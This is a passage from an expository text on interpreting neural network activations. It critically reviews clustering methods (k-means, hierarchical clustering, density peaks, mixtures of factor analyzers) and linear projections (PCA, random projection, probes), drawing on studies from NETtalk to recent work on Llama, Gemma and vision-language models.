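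Even when low intrinsic dimension keeps distances from concentrating, neighbours may not share a category. In the 50 data sets, the proportion of neighbours with the wrong label had a correlation of only 0.03 with intrinsic dimension. Other differences between the data sets could hide a real effect, but there is also a reason to expect a weak relation. Suppose that the irrelevant third unit in the cat-and-truck network varied by thousands. Distances would depend almost entirely on that unit, and the estimated dimension would be close to 1. The neighbours would be easy to rank, but their order would be unrelated to whether they were cats or trucks. A few dominant coordinates in a layer can therefore produce both a low estimate and neighbours from the wrong category.

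A single distance threshold may not work for every category. In *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured distances within and between classes in networks with four layers of 1,024 units. In the first layer of a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, classes whose members were farther apart also tended to be farther from the other classes. A threshold wide enough to hold a scattered class together could therefore merge two compact ones. The network labelled only 47% of new photographs correctly, so better networks may behave differently. Researchers who group vectors by distance should still check whether the groups have similar spreads.

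## Clusters found in trained networks

Researchers have grouped hidden activation vectors into clusters since the 1980s. Clustering algorithms compare many vectors at once, so the results depend less on any single neighbour. But the most common algorithms return clusters even when the data contain none, and a network's clusters can merely reproduce a pattern in its training data.

### NETtalk and Thornton's warning

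NETtalk, the pronunciation network that Shea discusses, takes in seven letters at a time and produces the sound of the middle one. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) trained a version with 80 hidden units until it was 95% correct on 1,000 common words. They sorted the training examples by letter and sound, so that the "c" in "cat" and the "c" in "city" counted separately, and averaged the hidden vectors for each combination.

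This gave 79 average vectors, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg arranged in a tree by the Euclidean distances between them. The first division separated all the vowels from all the consonants. The vowels then divided by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. They repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees agreed except in some details, which is the kind of recurrence that Shea's conditions on a vehicle require.

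The researchers averaged the vectors before pairing them up, although Shea writes that they paired individual training samples. The tree therefore shows that the averages fall into groups, but the individual vectors could still overlap a great deal. Averaging removes much of the variation between examples, as it did in the calculation with two clusters in 4,096 dimensions.

The training targets also helped the network separate vowels from consonants, because they already distinguished the two. According to the paper's appendix, 21 of the 26 output units stood mainly for features of articulation, such as "nasal" or "voiced", and each phoneme was represented by a combination of them, not by a single unit as Shea supposed. Every vowel's code included a height (low, medium or high), which almost no consonant's code did. The other five units marked stress on vowels, and the direction of the stressed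 syllable on other letters.

In *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, Thornton (1994) raised a similar doubt about clusters that seem to come from the network. Jeffrey Elman had trained a network to predict the next word in English sentences, and its hidden vectors formed a hierarchy of grammatical and semantic categories. Steven Finch and Nick Chater then found very similar categories without a network. They counted which words tended to occur near each common word in a large collection of messages from online discussion groups, then clustered the common words by these counts. Some of their groupings were better than Elman's.

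Thornton concluded that cluster analyses like Elman's primarily reflect the statistics of the training data, not the network. This goes further than the evidence, because a network that predicts words well probably has to learn the same statistics. Finch and Chater themselves took Elman's clusters as a sign that his network had learned them. But a tree of clusters can't show whether the network uses the categories or merely passes on a pattern in its input. Thornton also acknowledged that the evidence covered only one domain, language, and one type of network.

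### How clustering algorithms work

Hierarchical clustering, the method Sejnowski and Rosenberg used in the NETtalk study, starts with each vector in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one remains. The researcher has to choose how to measure the distance between two groups. The NETtalk study used complete linkage, which takes the largest distance between a member of one group and a member of the other. For the six photographs of cats and trucks, the merges among the cats and among the trucks happen at distances of 1 and 1.41, and the cats merge with the trucks at 6.40, a large jump that suggests two clusters.

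The k-means algorithm needs the number of clusters, *k*, in advance. It chooses *k* starting centres, often at random, and assigns each vector to the closest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, reassigns the vectors, and repeats these steps until no vector changes cluster. Each step lowers, or at least does not raise, the total

$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

where *μ*<sub>c(i)</sub> is the centre of the cluster that contains vector *xᵢ*. Different starting centres can lead to different final clusters. With *k* = 2, the algorithm separates the cats from the trucks, and the total is 93% lower than with a single centre.

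Both algorithms also find clusters where there are none. The series of 101 pictures that gradually turns a cat into a truck has evenly spaced vectors, but k-means with *k* = 2 still splits it in the middle and lowers the total squared distance to the cluster centers by 75%. Hierarchical clustering builds a tree with 100 merges from the same series, because it makes *n* − 1 merges for any *n* vectors. Researchers therefore need additional checks to tell whether the clusters are real.

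One check is to run the same algorithm on a null dataset, which resembles the real data but contains no clusters. The null could be points drawn from a single Gaussian cloud with the same average and covariance as the activation vectors. The result depends on the choice of null. Splitting a one-dimensional Gaussian cloud lowers the total by only 64%, so the total would fall by more for the 101 pictures even though they have no gap. Points spread evenly along a line would be a better comparison.

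Repeating the analysis with different starting centres or different samples shows whether the clusters are stable. Unstable clusters are poor candidates for representations, but stable ones may still be arbitrary. For example, the best two-cluster k-means solution for the 101 pictures always has its boundary in the middle.

Testing on held-out data, meaning data not used to find the clusters, guards against clusters that only fit accidents of the sample, but it does not determine how many clusters there are. Suppose points are spread evenly along a line. Dividing the line into *k* equal parts reduces the total squared distance between points and their cluster centers to 1/*k*² of its value with one cluster, which is 25% for two clusters and 1% for ten. New points from the same line give the same result, so the fit keeps improving as clusters are added, even though no number of clusters is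 correct.

Thornton's warning is a reason to also compare the trained network's clusters with those in the raw inputs and in the hidden vectors that an untrained network with random weights produces for the same inputs. If the same clusters appear there, they aren't evidence that the network learned anything. They could still be vehicles if the trained network uses them, but showing that it does would require other evidence.

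### Clusters in image classifiers

In some networks, training produces very clear clusters. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after the networks had stopped making errors on the training photographs. In the last layer before the output, the vectors for each class moved towards a single point, their average. The class averages also spread out evenly around the overall mean. With *C* classes, the cosine between any two averages, measured from that mean, approached

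$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

which is −0.11 for ten classes. The network's choice of label became equivalent to choosing the closest class average. The researchers called this pattern neural collapse.

In such a layer, location identifies the classes about as well as it could. But these clusters match the output labels, so they explain as little as Azhar's polytopes do. The collapse results from the layer's place in the network, because training keeps rewarding greater confidence in the right label, and by that point differences between two photographs with the same label are no longer useful.

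Earlier layers are under less pressure to remove these differences, since later layers can still do so. In *Intraclass clustering*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021) trained more than 500 image classifiers and looked for clusters within each class. They trained some of the networks only on broad labels such as "flowers", then measured whether the hidden layers still separated orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. The separation tended to increase with depth. The variation within each class, relative to the whole dataset, also tended to increase until it fell drastically in the second-to-last layer, probably as the network gathered each class together for the final classification.

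Networks that separated the subclasses more clearly also tended to label new photographs more accurately. Among those trained on broad labels, each of the four measures of clustering had an overall rank correlation with accuracy of 0.70 to 0.73. The best competing measure, based on how sensitive a network is to changes in its weights, reached 0.47. This partly answers Thornton, because all these networks learned from the same photographs, so the photographs alone can't explain why some had clearer clusters than others. The correlation doesn't prove that the clusters caused the higher accuracy, though the researchers varied eight training settings separately to make a coincidence less likely.

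Neural collapse is unlikely in language models for other reasons too. Many different words can follow the same text, so a language model, unlike a classifier, can't eliminate errors on its training data. Two texts with the same next word may require different probabilities for other words, which favors keeping their vectors apart. The evenly spread arrangement also needs *C* − 1 dimensions, or 49,999 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and language models have far fewer.

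### Peaks of density

Density-based clustering defines a cluster as a region where vectors are crowded together, with sparser regions separating it from other clusters. The researcher doesn't have to choose the number of clusters, but the method needs a threshold to distinguish real peaks in density from chance ones. The series of 101 pictures would count as one cluster because it has no sparse stretch to divide it.

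Doimo and colleagues (2020) applied this method to the activations that ImageNet photographs produced in the layers of large image classifiers. The early layers had a single peak. Later layers had peaks for broad groups of related categories, and peaks for individual categories appeared only near the output, in a sharp transition. If each peak is a representation, these networks have no separate representations of most categories until the last few layers. But a linear classifier might still recover a category from an earlier layer, since two groups can be separable without a sparse region between them.

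In principle, density also avoids one problem with distance. Multiplying one unit's activation by 5 divides the density by 5 everywhere, so every peak stays a peak. In practice, researchers have to estimate the density from distances to neighbours, which do depend on the scaling. If the *k* nearest of *n* points lie within a radius *r* in *d* dimensions, the estimated density is proportional to

$$\frac{k}{n\,r^{d}}$$

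With *d* = 100, a 1% larger radius lowers the density by a factor of 2.7. Small errors in the distances or in the estimate of *d* can therefore create or remove a peak.

### A mixture of Gaussian regions

Shafran and colleagues replaced distance with a probability model. They described the activations of a layer as a mixture of factor analyzers, a set of Gaussian regions that can each stretch in a few directions of their own. In region *k*, an activation vector is

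$$x=\mu_k+W_kz+\epsilon$$

Here *μₖ* is the centre of the region, and the columns of *Wₖ* are the directions in which the region stretches. The list *z* contains one normally distributed number for each of these directions, and *ε* is noise that varies independently on every coordinate. If the diagonal matrix *Ψ* holds the variances of the noise, the covariance of the region is *Cₖ* = *WₖWₖ*ᵀ + *Ψ*. The model for the whole layer adds up *K* regions, each with a weight *πₖ* for how common it is:

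$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,C_k)$$

Training starts from k-means centres and adjusts all these quantities together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The probability that a vector belongs to region *k* is then

$$R_k(x)=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_k,C_k)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathcal N(x\mid\mu_j,C_j)}$$

This can give a different answer from comparing distances to the centres. Suppose two equally common regions lie on a line, one centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and the other centred at 10 with a standard deviation of 5. A point at 4 is closer to the first centre but has a 99.7% probability of belonging to the second region, because it is 4 of the first region's standard deviations from the first centre and only 1.2 of the second region's from the second.

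A point's cluster can also be almost certain even when distances between points are useless for identifying it. In the earlier example of two round clouds in 4,096 dimensions, a model with the right centres and covariances typically gives odds of about *e*⁵⁰ to one that a point belongs to the cloud it came from.

A high probability means that a region fits the vector better than the other regions do. It does not necessarily mean that the region fits well, because the probabilities add up to 1 even for a vector far from every region. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and observe that such vectors have large reconstruction errors.

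The regions that fit best also depend on the direction of the axes. Because the model's noise is independent on each coordinate, rotating the whole space can change these regions, but rescaling a unit doesn't. Llama's weights can be adjusted to compensate for a rotation of the residual stream, so two versions of Llama with identical outputs could have different regions.

### Narrow regions, broad regions and their number

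Shafran and colleagues trained 12 such mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from Google. Each region had its own ten directions. To find out what the regions contained, they sampled some and gave another language model 25 highly probable text extracts from each.

Some regions were narrow and contained vectors for a single word, such as "in" or "National", in different contexts. Others were broad and covered a theme such as films or emotions. Directions within a region corresponded to finer distinctions. In the region for film and television, for example, one direction corresponded to fantasy and another to detective stories. In the region for "National", one corresponded to sports leagues and another to committees.

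The language model agreed perfectly with three human annotators about which of 29 regions were narrow or broad. People agreed much less about whether directions within a region reflected meaning or grammatical form (0.29 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the study's claims about that distinction are weaker.

Regions became narrower as the researchers added more of them. This shifted the balance towards narrow regions in Gemma, but most regions in Llama were still broad with 32,000. A theme could extend over several regions. Emotions, for example, had separate regions for happiness and surprise. For each of 670 regions from the mixtures of 8,000, the researchers looked at the three regions with the closest centres. At least one of the three had the same theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%.

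The method therefore does not determine how many representations a layer has. With 1,000 regions, happiness and surprise might share one representation, and with 32,000 each might have several. One could merge neighbouring regions that share a theme, but then the contents would determine the vehicles, and the regions would no longer identify the vehicles independently of their contents.

Held-out data do not determine the number of clusters either. The researchers measured how accurately the mixtures reconstructed new activation vectors. In layer 18 of Gemma, the mean squared error was 5.43 with 1,000 regions, 4.68 with 8,000 and 4.48 with 32,000. The error kept falling by smaller amounts, which one would expect if the activations formed many real clusters, but also if they formed a continuous shape that the mixture divided into ever smaller pieces.

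The local directions capture real structure, since k-means with the same number of clusters had errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as high. The paper reports that sparse autoencoders had lower errors than the mixtures in all settings, but its figures include exceptions. In layer 8 of Llama, the error was 0.023 for the autoencoder and at most 0.005 for the mixtures.

Shafran and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the starting centres and found that k-means gave the best fit. They measured how quickly training finished and how widely the centres spread out. Identifying a representation by its region requires a second run to find the same regions, and neither measure tests this. Comparing the regions with those found in a single stretched Gaussian cloud and in an untrained model would test whether they reflect clusters that the model learned.

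### Do the regions affect behaviour?

Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside a language model. A method has to pick out the part of an activation vector that carries a variable, and changing that part should change the model's answer as predicted. In the RAVEL task, the variables are facts about a place, such as its continent, country and language. In the MCQA task, the variable is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question.

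The table gives accuracy in per cent. Principal component analysis (PCA), sparse autoencoders and mixtures find their directions or regions without labels, though a later step uses labelled examples to select the relevant ones. Desiderata-based masking (DBM) and distributed alignment search (DAS) are supervised. DBM learns which units to change, and DAS learns the directions along which to change activations.

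| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
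| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures did better than the sparse autoencoders on every task and better than DBM on five of the eight. They did slightly better than DAS on continents but far worse on answer position. The researchers trained new mixtures on the benchmark's training examples, with 25 to 250 regions, instead of using the large ones described above, and reported the best combination of settings. Some of the advantage over autoencoders may come from this closer fit to the task.

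Two further tests examined which parts of the mixture mattered. On RAVEL with Gemma, the centres of the regions alone worked as well as the centres and local directions together. But a single factor analyzer, which has one centre and one set of directions for the whole layer, also matched the mixture on RAVEL. A place's continent can therefore be described either by a region or by a position along a few global directions, and the result gives no reason to prefer regions.

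For answer position, however, accuracy in Gemma fell from 80% to 39% when only the centres were used, and the single factor analyzer reached 35%. This suggests that both the regions and the directions inside them matter. The single analyzer had only as many directions as one region of the mixture, so the comparison is somewhat unfair. A global model with as many directions as all the regions together would be a stronger test.

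The researchers also tried to steer the models towards a region's theme. They moved the activation vector at the last position in the text part of the way to the region's centre:

$$x'=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k$$

The model continued the prompt "I think that" eight times for each of 15 values of *α*. GPT-4o-mini scored the continuations for fluency and for how well they matched a description of the region, and the researchers kept the best-scoring value of *α*. They did the same for sparse autoencoders, adding a multiple of a feature's direction.

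In Gemma, the median score for the mixtures was about twice that for the autoencoders. In Llama it was about a third higher, except in layer 8. The mixtures scored higher because the steered text matched the theme more closely, although it was slightly less fluent on average. Asking the model to discuss the concept worked better than either method, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method. Adding regions did not consistently improve steering, so steering scores can't be used to choose the right number of regions either.

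Moving towards a centre worked much better than adding the centre's vector to the activations, with an average score of 0.24 compared with 0.12 in the mixture with 32,000 regions. This is some evidence that the later layers depend on absolute location. But with *α* = 0.5, the new vector is half the original and half an average over many texts on the theme, so it is unsurprising that the output moves towards that theme. The experiment shows that the centre of a region is enough to produce the theme, but not whether the region's boundaries correspond to anything in the model.

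The mixtures also scored higher on the researchers' measure of interpretability, averaging 0.96 compared with 0.29 for the autoencoders. This measure is the share of a reconstruction's total length that comes from interpretable parts. However, the researchers tested the two methods differently. Human annotators judged whether a vector's position within its region placed it among similar texts, while a language model judged whether published descriptions of the autoencoders' features fitted the text. A mixture also has only two parts to interpret for each vector, the centre and the offset from it.

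### Regions shared by images and text

Vision-language models turn patches of an image into vectors and process them alongside text vectors. In *Through the LENS*, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026) extended the method to two such models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They fitted 8,192 regions to each of three layers per model, using equal numbers of image and text vectors sampled from captioned photographs. They called a region mixed if image and text vectors each made up less than 80% of its members.

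In LLaVA, the number of mixed regions rose from 0 in layer 8 to 55 in layer 16 and 472 in layer 29. In Qwen, it was 464 in layer 9, 61 in layer 18 and 128 in layer 27. Qwen adds image information at several early layers, which may explain the early peak. One of Qwen's mixed regions contained pictures of polar bears and text about them.

Even at the highest count, about 94% of the regions belonged mainly to images or mainly to text. If each region were one representation, a model would usually have different representations for a pictured object and its name.

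The steering results suggest that these separate regions can have similar effects. In layer 8 of LLaVA, where no region was mixed, Kachko and colleagues moved image-patch vectors towards the centres of image regions and scored 1.31 out of 2. Moving them towards the centres of text regions scored 1.24, so later layers apparently responded to locations in the text regions even though image vectors rarely occur there. Steering with an autoencoder scored 0.23 on the image-region version of the test, though it used the autoencoder's own concepts. Steering was less reliable in late layers.

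People also rated 80 of the outputs. The median was 1.64 for steering towards regions, 1.43 for prompting and 0.31 for the autoencoder.

The researchers then tested whether the regions help to match an image with its name. For 1,000 object categories, they compared a photograph with a picture of the written category name, first by the cosine similarity of the raw vectors, and then by descriptions of each vector that gave its membership probabilities and its position within each region. In layer 27 of Qwen, using these descriptions raised the proportion of correct first matches from 14.9% to 48.6%. LLaVA stayed below 5% on this task, but in matching photographs with names as text, the descriptions raised its score in layer 29 from 27.1% to 34.7%.

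Part of the improvement may come from the weakness of raw cosine similarity, which a few large coordinates can dominate. A simpler correction is to subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average text vector from each text vector. Comparing the two corrections would show how much the regions themselves contribute.

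## Linear projections and what they lose

To see how a layer's activation vectors are arranged, researchers usually reduce each vector to two or three numbers and plot those. In a linear projection, each new number is a weighted sum of the original coordinates. The plot can reveal a real gap between groups of vectors, but it can also hide the difference that determines the network's output. Some of the shapes it shows also appear in random data.

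### Principal component analysis

The most common linear projection is principal component analysis (PCA). It starts by subtracting the average vector *x̄* from every activation vector. It then forms the covariance matrix,

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^{\top}$$

whose diagonal entries are the variances of the single units, and whose other entries describe how pairs of units vary together. Along any direction *v* of length 1, the variance of the data is *v*ᵀ*Cv*. The first principal component is the direction in which this variance is greatest, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions perpendicular to those before it. These directions are the eigenvectors of *C*, which means that *Cv* = *λv*, where *λ* is the variance along *v*. The researcher keeps the first few and plots each centred vector's dot products with them.

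For the six photographs of cats and trucks, the average is (3.33, 2.83) and the first component is (−0.80, 0.60), which accounts for 98% of the variance. This component points almost exactly from the average truck to the average cat. PCA found this direction without using the labels because the photographs differ mainly in whether they show a cat or a truck.

Suppose a layer has three independent coordinates, and the next layer uses only the third. The first two each have a variance of 100. The third is 0 for trucks and 2 for cats, so its variance is 1 if the two classes are equally common. A plot of the first two principal components keeps 200/201 of the variance, or 99.5%, but cats and trucks are completely mixed in it, so anyone guessing the label from the plot would be right half the time.

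If a unit in the next layer computes the weighted sum *w*·*x*, the variance of its total is

$$\sum_k\lambda_k\,(w\cdot v_k)^2$$

A component therefore matters to that unit in proportion to its variance *λₖ* and to the square of the unit's weight along it, (*w*·*vₖ*)². PCA ranks components by *λₖ* alone. In a ReLU layer, rescaling the third coordinate by a factor of 20 would raise its variance to 400 and make it the first component, although the network's outputs could stay the same. PCA is safer in the residual stream of a Llama model, because rotations leave the plot unchanged.

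A component can also be important when it accounts for a small share of the variance. In the earlier example of two round clouds in 4,096 dimensions, the variance is 26 along the line joining the centres and 1 in every perpendicular direction. With 1,000 points from each cloud, PCA would find a first component close to this line. That component separates the clouds almost perfectly but accounts for only 0.6% of the total variance.

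### Elman's sentence network

PCA had an early success with grammar. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) trained a network with 70 hidden units to read artificial English sentences one word at a time and predict the next word. At each step, the network also received a copy of its previous hidden vector, which served as its memory. The input did not mark words as nouns or verbs, or as singular or plural.

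Elman then followed the hidden vector through test sentences such as "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The paths for these two sentences stayed apart along the second principal component through the relative clause, while the network still needed the subject's number to predict the main verb. They came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer mattered. The first and third components together separated verbs that need an object from those that can't have one.

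Components 1 and 11 showed how deeply one clause was embedded in another. An embedded clause followed the same path as the main clause, but shifted to one side. This pattern degraded after about three levels of embedding, and predictions worsened most in sentences where one clause interrupts another, which is where depth matters most. This is some evidence that the network used the pattern.

Elman found the embedding by examining many principal components, and a plot of the first two would have missed it. The 70 components form 2,415 pairs, enough for some to show patterns by chance. However, the embedding pattern appeared in all sentences with the same grammatical form, which chance would not explain. The network also kept some distinctions that its task did not require, such as the one between successive relative clauses at the end of a sentence. Elman warned that the plots might give an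 incomplete picture of the computation, because PCA is linear and the next layer can combine components nonlinearly.

### Smooth curves from random data

PCA can also draw smooth paths from data with no structure except their order. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied random walks, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. When the walk has many steps and far more dimensions than steps, component *k* accounts for a share

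$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance. The first component has 61% and the second 15%, so a plot of the two keeps about 76%. A researcher who saw these figures for real data might conclude that the data were nearly two-dimensional.

The plot also looks orderly. At step *t* of a walk with *n* steps, the position along component *k* is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*). Writing *θ* for π*t*/*n*, the first two coordinates are proportional to cos *θ* and cos 2*θ*. Because cos 2*θ* = 2cos²*θ* − 1, the plot is a parabola. Other pairs of components give other Lissajous curves, the figures that two oscillations at right angles trace. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the plots matched these curves closely.

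Random walks in many dimensions all give nearly the same PCA plot because their steps have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular to one another. The squared distance between two positions on any such walk is therefore nearly proportional to the number of steps between them, and a PCA plot depends only on the distances between points, apart from flips of its axes.

The study's real data were the weights of networks during training, not activation vectors. Near the middle of training, the roughly 25 million weights of the image classifier ResNet-50 traced curves much like those of a random walk. The same argument also applies to any activation vectors that can be ordered so that the squared distance between two of them is proportional to their separation in the order. If a researcher plotted a language model's vectors for the years 1950 to 2020 and found a parabola, that would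 be good evidence that nearby years have similar vectors. But the turning point at 1985 would only reflect the range of years sampled, and extending the sample back to 1900 would move it to 1960.

PCA can similarly find oscillating components in data where no signal oscillates. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses work by Shinn on how this happens with smooth signals and with signals that are shifted copies of one another. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) built a simple example from 1,000 copies of one random signal, each shifted by a random amount, with the end wrapping round to the beginning. The covariance between two positions then depends only on the gap between them, and the eigenvectors of any such covariance matrix are sine and cosine waves, whatever the original signal looked like.

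Dyer and Kording also describe three data sets with the same principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, several separate clouds, and points that trace the outline of a dinosaur. PCA calculates its directions from averages and covariances, which can be identical in data with and without clusters. In two dimensions, plotting the points would distinguish the three sets, but a list of components and their variances would not.

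### Features that a network computes equally well

In the example with three coordinates, the important one had little variance by design. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found that training can produce the same mismatch between importance and variance (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*). They trained small networks to output two independent features of a list of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new lists, and read both from the last hidden layer in the same way. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature still explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%.

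For a yes-or-no feature that is present in a proportion *p* of the inputs, the share of variance it explains is

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\text{total variance}}$$

where *Δ* is the difference between the average vectors with and without the feature. Both features were present half the time, so a tenfold difference in variance means that the two averages were about 3.2 times as far apart for the easy feature.

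A plot of the first two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature. When the researchers kept only those two components and ran the rest of the network, its output was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four components. Training the network on additional easy features moved the hard one into still later components.

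The network still made real use of the hard feature despite its small variance. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about either feature on every input, without changing its answers about the other, by adding or subtracting multiples of that feature's *Δ*. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change, as one would expect given that its two averages are closer together.

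They found two reasons for the imbalance. The first is that networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. The second is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. It can work out whether exactly one of *X* and *Y* is true by checking for "either, but not both", or for "*X* without *Y*, or *Y* without *X*". These methods use different intermediate results, which also account for some of the variance. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted the variance due to any pattern in its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

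Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because more training updates involve them. But part of the difference comes from the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one. The rare feature would therefore explain only 36% as much variance even if its averages were equally far apart.

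No fixed correction would remove these biases, because their direction varies. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the networks learned shape more slowly. Some small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, were slightly biased towards the hard feature. The tasks were artificial, so the tenfold gap does not indicate how large the effect would be in a large language model.

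Lampinen and colleagues point out that giving every direction equal weight would not help either. The last hidden layer had 64 units but fed only two outputs, so at least 62 dimensions had no effect on the answers. The 2024 paper suggests that sparse autoencoders may have a similar bias to PCA's, because omitting a feature with little variance adds little to their reconstruction error.

### Random projection

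Random projection avoids favouring directions with high variance by ignoring the data altogether. It multiplies every vector by the same matrix of random numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives a number of dimensions that is sufficient to preserve all the distances approximately. For *n* points and a tolerance *e* between 0 and 1, there is a linear projection to *k* dimensions, suitably rescaled, that changes every squared distance by a factor between 1 − *e* and 1 + *e*, as long as

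$$k\ge\frac{4\ln n}{e^2/2-e^3/3}$$

The proof starts with a single pair of points. With this many dimensions, a random projection changes the squared distance between them too much with probability at most 2/*n*². There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair fails is at most 1 − 1/*n*. Since this is less than 1, some projection must keep every pair's squared distance within the allowed error. Using 50% more dimensions reduces the probability of failure to less than 1/*n*.

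For 10,000 points, the bound requires about 7,900 dimensions at 10% distortion and about 1,020 at 30%. The formula does not include the original number of dimensions. The 10% bound is no use for a layer with 4,096 units because it exceeds the layer's width. Even at *e* = 1, which would allow distances to shrink to zero, the formula gives 221 dimensions, so it offers no support for plots in two or three dimensions.

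Random projections distort lengths more when they keep fewer dimensions. Across random projections to *k* dimensions, a vector's squared length has a standard deviation of about √(2/*k*) times its average, which is 4% for 1,020 dimensions and 100% for two. A two-dimensional plot can still be accurate if the points lie close to a plane and are projected onto it, but a random projection is chosen without regard to where the points lie.

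Random projection is more useful as preparation for another method. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein could not run PCA directly on 25 million weights, so they first projected them to 30,000 dimensions. For the 1,500 training steps in each of their samples, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma implies that the squared distances would almost certainly change by less than about 6%, which is accurate enough for PCA to produce nearly the same curves.

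But preserving distances is of little use when they are only weakly related to the categories. For the two clouds in 4,096 dimensions, projecting to a random 1,024 dimensions halves the distance between the centres relative to the noise in each direction. Even if the true centres were known, the error rate would rise from 3 in 10 million to about 0.6%. In a random two-dimensional plot, assigning points to the closer centre would typically be right only 54% of the time. Projecting onto the single direction that joins the centres would keep the original error rate.

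### Projections chosen with labels

If the researcher knows which vectors belong to which category, the labels can help to find such a direction. The simplest method subtracts one category's average from the other's. Linear discriminant analysis also takes account of the variation within the categories, choosing

$$w=S^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the averages and *S* is the covariance within the categories. Directions in which members of the same category vary a great deal get less weight. As with whitening, stretching the coordinates does not change the scores *w*·*x*, which is not true of PCA. A linear probe instead learns its weights by reducing classification errors on labelled examples. Given enough examples, a probe would find the one coordinate that mattered in the cat-and-truck layer with three coordinates.

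With too few examples, these methods can separate categories that don't exist. A probe on a layer with 4,096 units has 4,097 adjustable numbers, one weight per unit and a constant. With 4,097 activation vectors or fewer, it has at least as many adjustable numbers as labels to fit, so it can match any set of labels unless the vectors have some special arrangement, such as three on a line. By Cover's counting theorem, even 8,194 vectors with random labels have a 50% chance of being perfectly separable.

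Plots exaggerate differences for the same reason. Suppose a researcher draws 200 points from one round Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 1 on each coordinate, and randomly labels 100 of them "cat" and 100 "truck". The two averages will be about √(2 × 4,096/100), or 9, apart. Projecting the points onto the line between the averages produces two groups about nine standard deviations apart. New points from the same cloud would show no gap, so the researcher has to test the projection on held-out examples.

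Passing that test doesn't show that the network learned the distinction. In the 2024 study, Lampinen and colleagues recovered the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. The random weights had preserved enough information about the input for a linear classifier to recover the feature.

### What a linear projection can establish

An orthogonal projection such as PCA can shorten the distance between two vectors but never lengthen it. If a plot of the projection shows a gap between two groups, they are at least that far apart in the full space, so the plot can be good evidence that those particular vectors differ. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be far apart in directions it leaves out, so overlap is poor evidence that they are similar.

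| Conclusion from a plot | Check |
|---|---|
| Two categories differ in general | Apply the same projection to held-out examples, and repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels |
| The vectors follow a meaningful curve or wave | Run PCA on random walks or smooth random signals of the same length |
| Training created the distinction | Repeat the analysis on an untrained network |
| A category is absent from the layer | Look at later components and train a probe on the full vectors |
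| The kept directions are enough for the network | Remove the other directions and compare the outputs |

The last check needs unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets, then projected the queries and keys of one attention head onto a few directions found with a close relative of PCA. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On sequences with unfamiliar patterns, the original model was almost always right, but the simplified one often disagreed with it because it lacked the discarded directions.

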